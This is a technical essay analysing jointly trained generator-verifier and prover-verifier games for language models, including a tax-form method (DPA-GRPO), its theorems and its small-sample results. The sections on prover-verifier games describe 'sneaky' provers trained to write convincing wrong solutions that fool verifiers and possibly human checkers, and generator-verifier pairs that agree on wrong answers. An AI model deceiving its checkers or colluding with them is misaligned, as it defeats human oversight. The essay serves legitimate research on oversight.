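Yu and colleagues call their tax-form method dual paired-action group-relative policy optimisation (DPA-GRPO). They prove that, under standard premises, training follows the game's limiting differential equation, and that any isolated attracting point where it settles is stationary. They don't prove that it reaches a local Nash equilibrium. Their separate theorem describing such an equilibrium is wrong for the objective they train on, because a KL penalty leaves some probability on the worse action. Even so, the tax-form game is much better behaved than most two-player games because both players are scored against an answer key.

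### The moves on one line

Every line follows the same steps as the line 15 example. The generator drafts the line ($146,000 in the example) from the taxpayer's records and the lines completed so far, and the verifier either objects or stays silent. An objection leads to a revision ($147,097) and a choice between the two versions. Each objection is written as a "safety assurance case", which consists of a claim, an argument and evidence.

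The answer key lets the training program score both options at each decision, including the one the model didn't take. The verifier gets 1 for objecting to the $146,000 draft and would have gotten 0 for staying silent. The generator gets 1 for submitting the revision and would have gotten 0 for keeping the draft. The two options at each decision are the "paired actions" in the method's name.

Ordinary GRPO gives no signal when every sampled answer gets the same reward. Pairing avoids this for the verifier, because one of its two options always earns 1 and the other 0, so the normalised advantages are always +1 and −1. The generator still gets a signal only when exactly one of the two versions in its pair is correct.

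A line can end in eight ways:

| Draft | Verifier | After the objection | Verifier's reward | Submitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Silent | – | 1 | Right |
| Right | Objects | Generator still submits a right value | 0 | Right |
| Right | Objects | Generator switches to a wrong revision | 0 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Silent | – | 0 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Objects | Revision is right, generator submits it | 1 | Right |
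| Wrong | Objects | Revision is right, generator keeps the draft | 1 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Objects | Revision is wrong, generator keeps the draft | 1 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Objects | Revision is wrong, generator submits it | 1 | Wrong |

Each training step samples a batch of lines, plays them out and then updates both models. Each update is a policy-gradient step on the paired rewards, with a KL penalty (coefficient β = 0.04) that keeps each model close to its own reference model.

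### Best actions that don't depend on the other player

The $146,000 draft is wrong whatever policy produced it, so the verifier should object regardless of how often the generator makes mistakes or what it would do after an objection. When the generator makes its last choice, with both versions available, it should submit the right one, however the verifier behaves on other lines. In each case, the worse option is dominated at that input, meaning that it earns less against every strategy of the other player.

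The payoff table with the careful or guessing generator lacked this property, so its players kept responding to each other in a cycle. Scoring against an answer key prevents this cycle.

*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) proves that when players favour actions with high accumulated payoffs, the probability that they play a dominated action tends to zero. Under exponential learning, the most common version, it does so exponentially fast. If the verifier starts with even odds of objecting or staying silent on line 15, and objecting earns 1 more than silence, the odds of silence after t units of time are exp(−t).

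Plain policy gradient is much slower than exponential learning, because its steps shrink as the worse action becomes rare. After 25 units of time, the probability of silence would be about 10⁻¹¹ under exponential learning but still about 5% under policy gradient. Neither figure applies directly to a network, where changing the response to one draft also changes the response to others.

Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) prove in *Survival of the strictest* that, for a broad family of such learning rules, an equilibrium attracts nearby play with arbitrarily high probability if and only if it is strict. An equilibrium is strict when each player's strategy is that player's only best response. Correct play in the tax-form game is nearly strict, except for ties such as when the draft and the revision are both wrong and the generator earns nothing either way.

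The reward for the first draft can be defined in two ways. One is to base it on the value the generator finally submits. If the verifier then catches 90% of wrong drafts and the generator repairs 90% of those, a wrong draft earns 0.81 on average, and a correct one earns only 0.19 more, assuming that correct drafts survive any objection. If every wrong draft were caught and repaired, the difference would be zero, and a generator that always wrote a wrong draft and then fixed it would be at an equilibrium. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a penalty for objections or revisions would rule it out.

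If we set aside the keep-or-revise choice for now, and the reward for a draft depends only on whether that draft is right, the generator's gradient doesn't involve the verifier's parameters, so the entry b in the game Jacobian is zero. With one parameter per player, the eigenvalues are a and d, the players' own curvatures. Every strict local Nash equilibrium is therefore an attractor of the dynamics, and every stationary point with negative eigenvalues is a local Nash equilibrium. The same holds with many parameters, where the eigenvalues are those of the two players' Hessians.

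Some coupling returns because a network can't treat every input separately. If the verifier can't tell a class of drafts apart and 55% of them are wrong, objecting to all of them earns 0.55 on average and staying silent earns 0.45. If the generator improves until only 45% are wrong, the verifier's best response switches to silence. The verifier also affects what the generator learns, because its objections determine which lines the generator practises revising. With known answers the players have little conflict of interest, but each still determines part of the other's training data.

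### Two lemmas and two theorems

Yu and colleagues first analyze the game without the KL penalty. In Lemma 1, they state that if the verifier gives positive probability to the lower-reward action on a set of inputs that actually occurs, some small change to its parameters raises its average reward. Lemma 2 is the same result for the generator's choice between keeping and revising its answer after an objection.

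On line 15, if the verifier objects with probability q, its average reward is q. Raising its log-odds of objecting by a small amount δ adds about q(1 − q)δ, which is 0.24δ at q = 0.39. This gain is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so at any such q the verifier can raise its average reward by objecting more often.

Both lemmas assume non-degeneracy, which roughly means that a small change in the weights can shift probability towards the better action on those inputs without losing more on other inputs. The verifier that can't tell its drafts apart violates this assumption. Its best policy is to object every time, which is the wrong action on 45% of the lines, and no small change to its weights improves on that policy.

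Theorem 2 extends the conclusion to the penalised game. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player gives positive probability to a lower-reward action on inputs that occur. The proof needs a further assumption, which Yu and colleagues call KL-dominance. Along each direction that the lemmas identify, the first-order gain in reward must be at least as large as the first-order rise in the penalty. If a player at an equilibrium gave a lower-reward action positive probability, the lemmas would give a direction that raises that player's reward. By KL-dominance, the same direction would also raise the full objective, so the point wouldn't be an equilibrium.

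A softmax with finite parameters gives both options some probability, so the theorem's conclusion can't hold wherever the two rewards differ, even without the penalty. Under the theorem's assumptions, the game therefore has no local Nash equilibrium at finite parameters, and the players can only approach the limit that the theorem describes.

Theorem 3, which concerns training, makes the usual assumptions of the differential-equation method: smooth gradients, bounded parameters, zero-mean noise, suitably shrinking step sizes, summable bias and repeated visits to every branch. Yu and colleagues also assume bounded rewards and advantages, and allow the algorithm to keep the parameters bounded by projecting them back into a fixed region.

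Yu and colleagues conclude that the updates form an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory of the game's differential equation, and that every isolated, asymptotically stable limit point is stationary. Most of this comes from the general theory of tracking, to which they add a check that their alternating updates fit it.

Once tracking is established, stationarity follows almost by definition, because both gradients are zero wherever the smooth motion comes to rest. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the run settles at such a point, and it allows for a cycle. Yu and colleagues also state that the limit is a local Nash equilibrium only if each role is at a local optimum of its own objective. They assume this property rather than derive it, and an attracting stationary point can lack it, as the spiralling game showed.

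The projection creates another gap, because a projected run can stop at a point that isn't stationary in the sense the theorem claims. Without an effective penalty, the verifier always gains by raising its log-odds of objecting to the $146,000 draft. The run would raise those log-odds to the edge of the permitted region and stop there, where the gradient isn't zero.

### Why the KL penalty preserves some mistakes

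With a working penalty, the log-odds stop at a finite value, which is easy to calculate for a choice between two actions. Let q be the probability of the better action, q₀ its probability under the reference model and Δ the difference between the two rewards. Up to a constant, the player maximises

qΔ − β[q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

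(1 − q)/q = (1 − q₀)/q₀ × exp(−Δ/β).

The odds of the worse action are thus its odds under the reference model times exp(−Δ/β), which is the two-action case of the formula that DPO inverts. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces that formula through control theory and statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Exponential learning stopped at time 1/β gives the same factor, so a penalty of β = 0.04 has the same effect as stopping after 25 units of time.

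For a single draft on line 15, Δ is 1 and the factor is exp(−25), about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible in practice. But for the verifier that can't tell its drafts apart, Δ is the average difference, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and the factor is exp(−2.5), about 0.08. If the reference model was evenly split, this verifier still takes the worse action 7.6% of the time at its optimum. The factor is greater than zero for every positive β, so Theorem 2's conclusion is false for the penalised game. Yu and colleagues also describe the penalised choices using odds that depend on the reward gap, which agrees with the formula but not with the theorem.

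The faulty step is KL-dominance. Suppose the verifier at this optimum shifts a further 0.001 of probability from the worse action to the better one. Its reward rises by 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Its penalty rises by β (0.04) times the change in log-odds from the reference model (2.5) times 0.001, which is also 0.0001. The two increases cancel, as they must at any smooth optimum. Yu and colleagues require only that the increase in reward be no smaller than the increase in penalty, which is true here, but they wrongly treat this as equivalent to an improvement in the full objective. The form of KL-dominance that the proof needs therefore fails at the points the theorem is meant to describe.

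The theorem can be corrected. If the network can adjust each input's odds separately, then at a local equilibrium of the penalised game, the odds of every worse action equal the reference odds times exp(−Δ/β). With an answer key and β = 0.04, this result is almost as strong as the original claim, but it is much weaker where rewards are noisy or the differences between actions are small.

### Whether the loss has the right gradient

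Theorem 3 assumes that the average update is the gradient of each player's objective. Whether this holds depends on how the loss weights the two options in a pair and how the penalty enters the loss.

If the loss weights each option by its current probability, the average update is the gradient of average reward, q(1 − q)∇s on line 15, where s is the verifier's log-odds of objecting. Yu and colleagues compare their method to preference optimisation, which suggests equal weights. The update is then ½∇log q − ½∇log(1 − q) = ½∇s, which is about twice the true gradient at q = 0.39 and about 500 times at q = 0.001. The larger update may well be an advantage, because it would help a verifier out of the stall in which it almost never objects. If every input had its own log-odds, they would grow at a constant rate, as in exponential learning. But the equal-weight update doesn't follow the vector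 field in Theorem 3, and the discrepancy doesn't fade with time, so it can't count as one of the theorem's summable biases.

The penalty is more treacherous. A natural way to implement it is to put β log(π/π_ref) for the sampled action in the loss and let the software differentiate it. The reference probability is a constant, so the gradient is β∇log π, and its average over a model's own samples is zero:

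Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0.

On line 15 with q = 0.39, a sampled objection contributes 0.61 per unit of log-odds and a sampled silence −0.39. Weighted by their probabilities, these are 0.39 × 0.61 and 0.61 × (−0.39), which cancel. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found mistakes of this general kind in several open-source projects and papers. They note that the term merely adds noise. (With both options of a pair included at equal weight, the term would be worse than useless, because it would push their probabilities further apart whatever the reference model.)

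Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this term on language models in *A Comedy of Estimators*. In theory, training with it should behave like training with no penalty. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, it made training unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unstable at three of the four values of β they tried. Training was stable when they instead subtracted the same log-ratio from the reward without differentiating through it, which gives the correct gradient.

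GRPO's published form differentiates a different estimate of the KL divergence, with lower variance. For a single choice, Tang and Munos show that its average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π), which has a different optimum. For a reference model that is evenly split and β = 0.04, the three versions lead to very different odds of the worse action:

| How the penalty enters | Reward gap 1 | Reward gap 0.1 |
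|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio subtracted from the reward | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 |
| Log-ratio differentiated in the loss | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |
| GRPO's estimate differentiated in the loss | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The penalty in the middle row has no average effect, so the log-odds grow without limit and the game has no equilibrium at finite parameters. If the tax-form code uses that version, Theorem 3 applies to a game without a penalty. If the code uses GRPO's version, the theorem applies to a game in which the verifier, at equilibrium, fails to flag 2% of the errors it can recognise. The difference hardly matters for the actual experiment, because training starts at the reference model, where the correct penalty has no gradient, and lasts at most 30 steps.

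### Results on ten or eleven tax returns

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open-weight models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to the model) for each role. They compared the trained pair with the untrained generator and with three methods that train only the generator: GRPO and its variants DAPO and GSPO. They scored each system by the share of tax-form lines for which it submitted exactly the right value.

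| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| GRPO | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DAPO | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| GSPO | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DPA-GRPO | 0.53 | 0.57 |

DPA-GRPO has the highest score at both model sizes, but the test set is tiny. The tax returns come from *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 cases built from the tests for a commercial tax engine. Yu and colleagues used 80% of the cases for training, which leaves 10 or 11 returns for testing. Each return has 19 scored lines, so the test covers 190 or 209 lines. DPA-GRPO leads GRPO by about two lines with the smaller model and DAPO by about four with the larger one.

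*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n independent right-or-wrong questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). If the lines were independent, a score of 0.57 would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.64. That interval includes every other score for the 8B model, including its score before training.

Both methods faced the same returns, so comparing them line by line removes some of the noise. But even the most favourable split, in which DPA-GRPO got four lines right that DAPO got wrong and never the reverse, would be weak evidence, because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight.

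The lines aren't independent either. Bock and colleagues observe that one mistake often causes others further down the return. In one of their configurations, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% of lines right and 31% of whole returns. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 2% of returns without a mistake. On three benchmarks with related questions, Miller found that accounting for how the questions were grouped multiplied the standard error by between 1.1 and 3. In the extreme case where each return was all right or all wrong, the standard error here would be about 15 points.

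Yu and colleagues report 95% intervals in one figure, but those treat each line as independent, and a lead of four lines could come from one early mistake on one return. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the normal approximation fails on small test sets with grouped questions, even after the standard adjustment for grouping. None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs.

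The three scores that Yu and colleagues list for training returns add little evidence. All the values are close to multiples of 1/19, which suggests that each score comes from a single return. With the 8B model, DPA-GRPO beats GSPO by one line on the first return and ties on the other two. The 4B model rises from 0.41 to 0.53, but GRPO without a verifier already reaches 0.52, so most of that gain comes from training the generator at all. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training a verifier alongside the generator improves accuracy.

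### What the verifier learned

Yu and colleagues also compared how often each outcome occurred before and after training, pooling the lines from five steps at a time. Correct drafts that the verifier accepted rose from 27.4% to 42.4% of lines. Wrong drafts that it accepted fell from 55.3% to 37.2%. Wrong drafts that the generator kept after an objection, because the revision was wrong too, rose from 9.3% to 16.6%.

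The first two changes are improvements. The five remaining outcomes together fell from 8.0% to 3.8%, so the verifier can't have achieved these improvements by objecting to everything. The third change is less clearly an improvement. Yu and colleagues present it as evidence that the generator became better at rejecting bad revisions. In one example, the generator drafted a tax liability of $12,222.30, produced a revision of $11,080.34 after an objection and kept the draft. Both figures were wrong, so keeping and revising each scored 0 and the paired update favored neither.

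A simpler explanation is that the verifier objected to more wrong drafts. Among the errors that the verifier missed or the generator kept after an objection, the share with an objection rose from 14% to 31%. The generator could have kept more errors after objections even if the way it responded to them had not changed.

On the test returns, the 8B verifier accepted a correct draft on 43% of lines and objected to a correct draft that the generator kept on 13%. It accepted a wrong draft on 30%, and on 11% it objected to a wrong draft that the generator kept over a wrong revision. It therefore missed about 70% of wrong drafts and objected to about a quarter of correct ones. Its average reward was at most about 0.57, while never objecting would have yielded at least 0.56. The 4B verifier did somewhat better, averaging about 0.58 against 0.53 for never objecting. It objected to hardly any correct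 drafts but missed about 85% of the wrong ones.

These rates are far from the penalised equilibrium for a verifier that can recognise each error, where the odds of silence would be around 10⁻¹¹. Either these verifiers can't recognise most errors, or 30 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ were far too few to change their behaviour, or both. Poor test returns alone don't disprove an equilibrium, because they weren't part of the training objective. But the verifier also missed errors on 37% of lines in the later training window.

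### Did the revisions use the answer key?

During training, the generator writes up to five candidate revisions after an objection, and the program selects one by scoring them against the answer key. Yu and colleagues don't describe a separate procedure for testing. If the test runs also used this one, the pair's revisions were selected using the answer key, an advantage the other methods lacked.

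Such help can matter a great deal. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined earlier reports that models could correct their own reasoning. When the correct answers were used to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that telling a model only whether its first answer was right improved accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided reflection, largely by stopping it from changing right answers.

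In the tax-form experiment, the first drafts alone would have scored about as well as the whole procedure. With the 8B model, 43% of lines had correct drafts that the verifier accepted, and another 13% had correct drafts that survived an objection. These add up to 56%, and the final accuracy was 57%, so successful repairs account for about 1% of lines, or roughly two lines in the test set. With the 4B model, the same calculation gives zero. Rounding could hide a few more repairs in each case.

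So even if the answer key did select the revisions, it can't have inflated the final accuracy much compared with submitting every first draft. Any advantage DPA-GRPO has over the other methods therefore comes from better first drafts. Exchanges like the one on line 15, where an objection led to a correct revision, are rare at test time.

Both models are also small for this task. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested stronger models on the benchmark's returns for the following tax year. GPT-6 got 83.2% of cells right when it filled in the forms directly, and all of them right when it wrote a program for the forms and debugged it on other returns. A verifier with access to such a program would miss no errors.

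Yu and colleagues recommend trying their method where supervision is noisy, incomplete or partly subjective. The analysis would lose its main simplification in such settings. If a fallible judge scored the drafts, the verifier's best action on each draft would be to agree with the judge, and the generator could gain by finding wrong answers that the judge accepts.

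## Prover-verifier games and jointly trained reasoners

In the tax-form game, the best judgment on a draft doesn't depend on the generator's objective. In a prover-verifier game, the generator, here called the prover, has an incentive to mislead because it is rewarded when the verifier accepts a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right. The verifier is rewarded for the right answer but needs the prover's help to find it, so how it should interpret a message depends on the prover's policy.

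*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its game from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but trusted verifier. The goal is to train a protocol that is complete, meaning some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false one.

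### A message game with two inputs

Their toy game can be described with a claim that is true half the time. Only the prover knows whether it is true. If it is, the prover sends either a proof or a blank. If it is false, the prover cannot forge a proof, so it sends either an admission or a blank. The verifier sees only the message and states a probability that the claim is true.

The verifier maximises the average log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The prover maximises the average log of the probability the verifier gives to "true", even when the claim is false. Let p be the probability that the prover sends the proof when the claim is true, and h the probability that it sends the admission when the claim is false.

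The verifier's best response to a blank is the share of blanks that come from true claims, (1 − p)/(2 − p − h). Anil and colleagues add a little smoothing, which keeps the verifier's outputs away from 0 and 1. With a smoothing strength of 0.05, the verifier outputs about 0.95 for a proof and 0.05 for an admission. If p = h = ½, it outputs 0.5 for a blank.

Suppose the prover follows its own gradient and treats these answers as fixed. On a true claim, replacing a blank with a proof raises its score by log(0.955/0.5), or about 0.65. On a false claim, replacing a blank with an admission changes its score by log(0.045/0.5), or about −2.40. So p rises and h falls. As p rises, a larger share of the blanks come from false claims, so the verifier assigns blanks a lower probability of being true, which increases the gain from replacing a blank with a proof. Training ends at p = 1, where every true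 claim comes with a proof and the verifier rejects everything else.

Now suppose the prover takes the verifier's reaction into account. Sending more proofs makes the verifier more suspicious of blanks, which the prover still sends half the time. At p = h = ½ this effect is worth −0.91, so the benefit of raising p becomes 0.65 − 0.91 = −0.26, and p falls. For h, the effect has the opposite sign, but the total is still negative, at −1.49. Training ends at p = h = 0, where the prover sends only blanks and the verifier answers 0.5 to all of them. (Anil and colleagues call the two sets of gradients exact opposites, but h falls in both.)

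| | Informative protocol | Useless protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Order of play | Both players choose at once | The prover commits, then the verifier responds |
| Objectives | As above | The same |
| Learning speeds | The verifier learns much faster | Any, according to the theorem |
| Prover's gradient | Treats the verifier as fixed | Includes the verifier's response |
| Prover's messages at the end | A proof for every true claim | Blanks only |

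The learning speeds matter less than they appear to in the table, because both proofs keep the verifier at its best response throughout. The two results differ because of the extra term in the prover's gradient. In the earlier example of care and trust, a slow player that ignored this term missed a gain. Here the prover also misses a gain by ignoring it, but the verifier benefits.

The prover's average score is about −0.69 when it sends only blanks and −1.57 under the informative protocol, so it does better with blanks. This is because its score is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "true". A verifier at its best response gives "true" an average probability of 0.5 whatever the prover does, since half the claims are true. The prover can only change how much that probability varies, and low values reduce the average logarithm more than high values raise it. If the prover's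 objective were the average probability itself, a prover that moved first would be indifferent between proofs and blanks.

The proof of the informative result uses a two-timescale argument for exact gradients, so it doesn't cover sampling noise. The limit is also not an isolated point, because once p = 1, the verifier treats admissions and blanks alike, and h can take any value below 1.

### Equilibria in which nobody listens

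Anil and colleagues also varied who commits first and when the players see the question, which gives eight versions of the game. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its policy, it can choose the right answer without learning to check. If the prover commits first, it floods the verifier with useless messages. Complete and sound protocols are equilibria in only three versions, one where both players choose simultaneously before seeing the question and two where the verifier commits first.

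When the verifier leads in this way, every Stackelberg equilibrium is complete and sound. Under simultaneous play, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the prover sends only blanks and the verifier answers 0.5 to every message. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore any proof and the prover sends none for the verifier to learn from.

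The convergence theorem avoids this equilibrium by assuming that every message starts with positive probability. Even rare proofs then give the verifier some training signal, though the signal is very weak if only one true claim in a thousand comes with a proof. In practice, Anil and colleagues pretrained the prover on the task so that its early messages would carry information.

They also tested a visual version, in which the verifier has to name the colour of a small plus sign but can look at only part of the image, and uses the prover's message to choose where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and tried to fool it by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. Its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. Both attacks always fooled a verifier that had been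 trained with a fully cooperative prover.

Those are good results for the protocol, but they come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs. Anil and colleagues chose checkpoints this way because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiment shows that training can pass through a nearly sound protocol, but not that it converges to one.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

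Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to large language models to get solutions that people can check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. When they trained a prover only for correctness, its solutions became harder to follow, and contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

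One model plays either a helpful or a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. Training rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. The verifier is a much smaller model that learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game where the verifier leads, an equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. The theorem allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, but puts two conditions on its reward. A solution that fits the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, wrong for a sneaky one) must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one must earn more. The theorem doesn't provide a way to reach an equilibrium, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have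 no guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks.

The reward that worked best in training breaks the first condition, because it gives −1 to any solution with a below-average verifier score, even one that fits the prover's role. A reward designed to satisfy both conditions did worse in training. Under that reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer and fewer steps to fool the verifier between rounds 1 and 3. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors. They also say they may not have tuned this version well.

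In each round of training, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier provers, and then the prover trains against that verifier. Both models start every round from their original weights, so rounds differ only in the mixture of solutions the verifier trains on. A round stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The verifier could still gain from more training then, so the stopping point isn't an equilibrium.

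The sneaky prover took longer to succeed in later rounds, which is the evidence of progress. Kirchner and colleagues checked this with separate attackers that had only the sneaky role. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of its compute remained exploitable until round 4, and training became unstable when verifiers had a ten-thousandth. Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

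By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover solved more problems than the original model did. It still solved fewer than a prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. This would suggest that fooling a small model carries over to fooling people, but the result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

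### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee try to remove this loss of accuracy by splitting the prover in two. They first train a solver for correctness alone and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, and earns reward only for keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer, writes convincing arguments for a wrong one.

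With Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, the solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%. A conventional prover trained on the same data got 22.3%, a much larger drop than Kirchner and colleagues found. Kim and Lee note that their conventional prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the drop. Separating solving from translation preserved accuracy in this experiment, but its effect on legibility is unknown because Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

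Kim and Lee prove that, with the verifier as leader, the equilibria of their game are exactly the cases where the translator keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. The training reward again differs from the theorem's. When the solver is wrong, the theorem requires the faithful translator's reward to rise with the verifier's score, but in training that reward falls as the score rises above average.

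They also restart both models each round, which ends the continuous path of parameters that the differential-equation method follows. Only the collection of past solutions carries over, so convergence would have to mean that the collection's composition stops changing and that each new pair of models behaves like the last.

The weights on past rounds then act as step sizes. Kirchner and colleagues weight every earlier round equally, so the influence of each new round shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds. Kim and Lee double the weight each round, so the newest round always makes up at least half of the mixture. This is equivalent to a constant step size of about ½, and a new exploit can change the verifier's training data as much in round 50 as in round 5. Neither paper proves convergence. Kim and Lee report training curves for only two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer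 to find convincing arguments in the second.

### A verifier that scores every step

*RL Tango* (2025) drops the sneaky role and uses the verifier to give the generator more detailed feedback. The generator solves a mathematics problem in steps, and the verifier writes a judgment of each step and then an overall verdict. The generator earns 1 for a correct final answer. It also gains 1/K for each of its K steps that the verifier approves and loses 1/K for each that the verifier rejects. The verifier earns 1 if its overall verdict matches the answer key, plus a bonus for following the required format. Training alternates between a fixed number of generator updates and a fixed number of verifier updates.

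As in DPA-GRPO, training checks the generator's final answer and the verifier's judgment of it against the answer key, but nothing directly rewards the verifier for judging the steps correctly. Both models therefore earn full reward if the generator reaches the right answer by a faulty argument and the verifier approves every step, but not if they agree on a wrong answer. *RL Tango* reports some evidence that the models seldom agreed on faulty reasoning. The verifier did very well on ProcessBench, a benchmark of step-by-step judgments, and both models improved on an artificial task where the correct label of every step was available.

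Early in training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to call everything incorrect. *RL Tango* describes this as a "trivial but locally stable solution". If nine solutions in ten are wrong, the verifier gets an average reward of 0.9 without checking anything. It can keep doing this for a long time, like the verifier in the earlier payoff table that had almost stopped checking.

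The remedy is to give more weight to judgments of correct solutions. Each judgment's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind, correct or wrong, so nine wrong solutions to one correct one count as three to one. The verifier then gains by approving a solution when the evidence favours "correct" by more than 3 to 1, instead of 9 to 1. Without any evidence, its best policy is still to reject everything. The reweighting also changes the game, because the verifier now maximises a weighted accuracy, and the weights change as the generator improves.

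Compared with training on final answers alone, the method improved accuracy by an average of 25.5% on five mathematics competitions and 7.3% on four other reasoning benchmarks. These are relative gains, averaged over three training algorithms. The researchers give no convergence result, and they use "locally stable" to describe what they observed, not something they proved.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

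Without an answer key, the two roles can also agree on wrong answers. *CoVerRL* takes the most common of 32 sampled answers as the provisional label. Suppose 24 samples give the same wrong answer and 8 give the right one. The verifier checks up to 8 of the solutions that reach the common answer, and if it accepts at least 5 of 8, that answer becomes the label. The generator then earns reward for the wrong answer, and the verifier earns reward for accepting it and for rejecting the right one. Each role can increase its expected reward by becoming more confident in the mistake, and once both are fully confident, neither can gain by changing.

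If the verifier accepts 4 or fewer, the question is left out of that round of training. This protects the generator from a bad label, but neither model learns the right answer. Dropping the question also means the verifier never earns reward for rejecting a common answer, even a wrong one. Its only examples of wrong solutions are those that reach the least common answer, and it has to generalise from them to the errors that most samples share.

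With the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded about 5% of correct ones. Label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Training on the common answer without a verifier left label accuracy at around 70%, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% as the samples became more alike. Across three models, adding the verifier raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 4.7 to 5.9 points, including the gains from revising rejected answers.

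About half of the wrong solutions still passed the filter late in training, so the experiment doesn't rule out a slow drift towards shared errors in a longer run. The theoretical appendix of *CoVerRL* explains why the method trains the verifier on equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, but it doesn't address convergence. The balance seems to matter a great deal. A variant without it, which also used a different training algorithm, came to reject almost every solution, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

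Sharing one set of weights also means that any change to the generator changes the verifier, so the definition of a local Nash equilibrium doesn't apply to the weights. It can still apply to the two policies, as in the example above.

### Convergence without training the models

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of agreement in a game simple enough to analyse. A language model often gives one answer when asked a question and a different one when asked to judge the candidate answers. The game reconciles the two. A coin flip determines whether the generator should pick a correct or an incorrect answer from a short list. The discriminator sees only the chosen answer and guesses how the coin fell. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right.

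This is a potential game because the players share one payoff. However, that payoff doesn't depend on whether their answer is true. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players get the maximum payoff when both treat Honolulu as correct, but also when both treat Nairobi as correct. Jacob and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for diverging from the language model's original probabilities. The game remains a potential game because each penalty depends on only one player's policy.

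The penalty doesn't always remove the wrong equilibrium. Suppose there are only two candidates and both players start out 80% in favour of Honolulu. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player's probability g of matching Honolulu with "correct" and Nairobi with "incorrect" satisfies

log(g/(1 − g)) = log(0.8/0.2) + (2g − 1)/(2 × 0.1).

One solution is g ≈ 0.998, but another is g ≈ 0.04, where both players are about 96% in favour of Nairobi. The second solution disappears only if the players start out more than about 86% in favour of Honolulu. At 80%, they reach the right answer because learning starts on the side that leads to it. If the language model leans towards Nairobi, they will probably agree on Nairobi.

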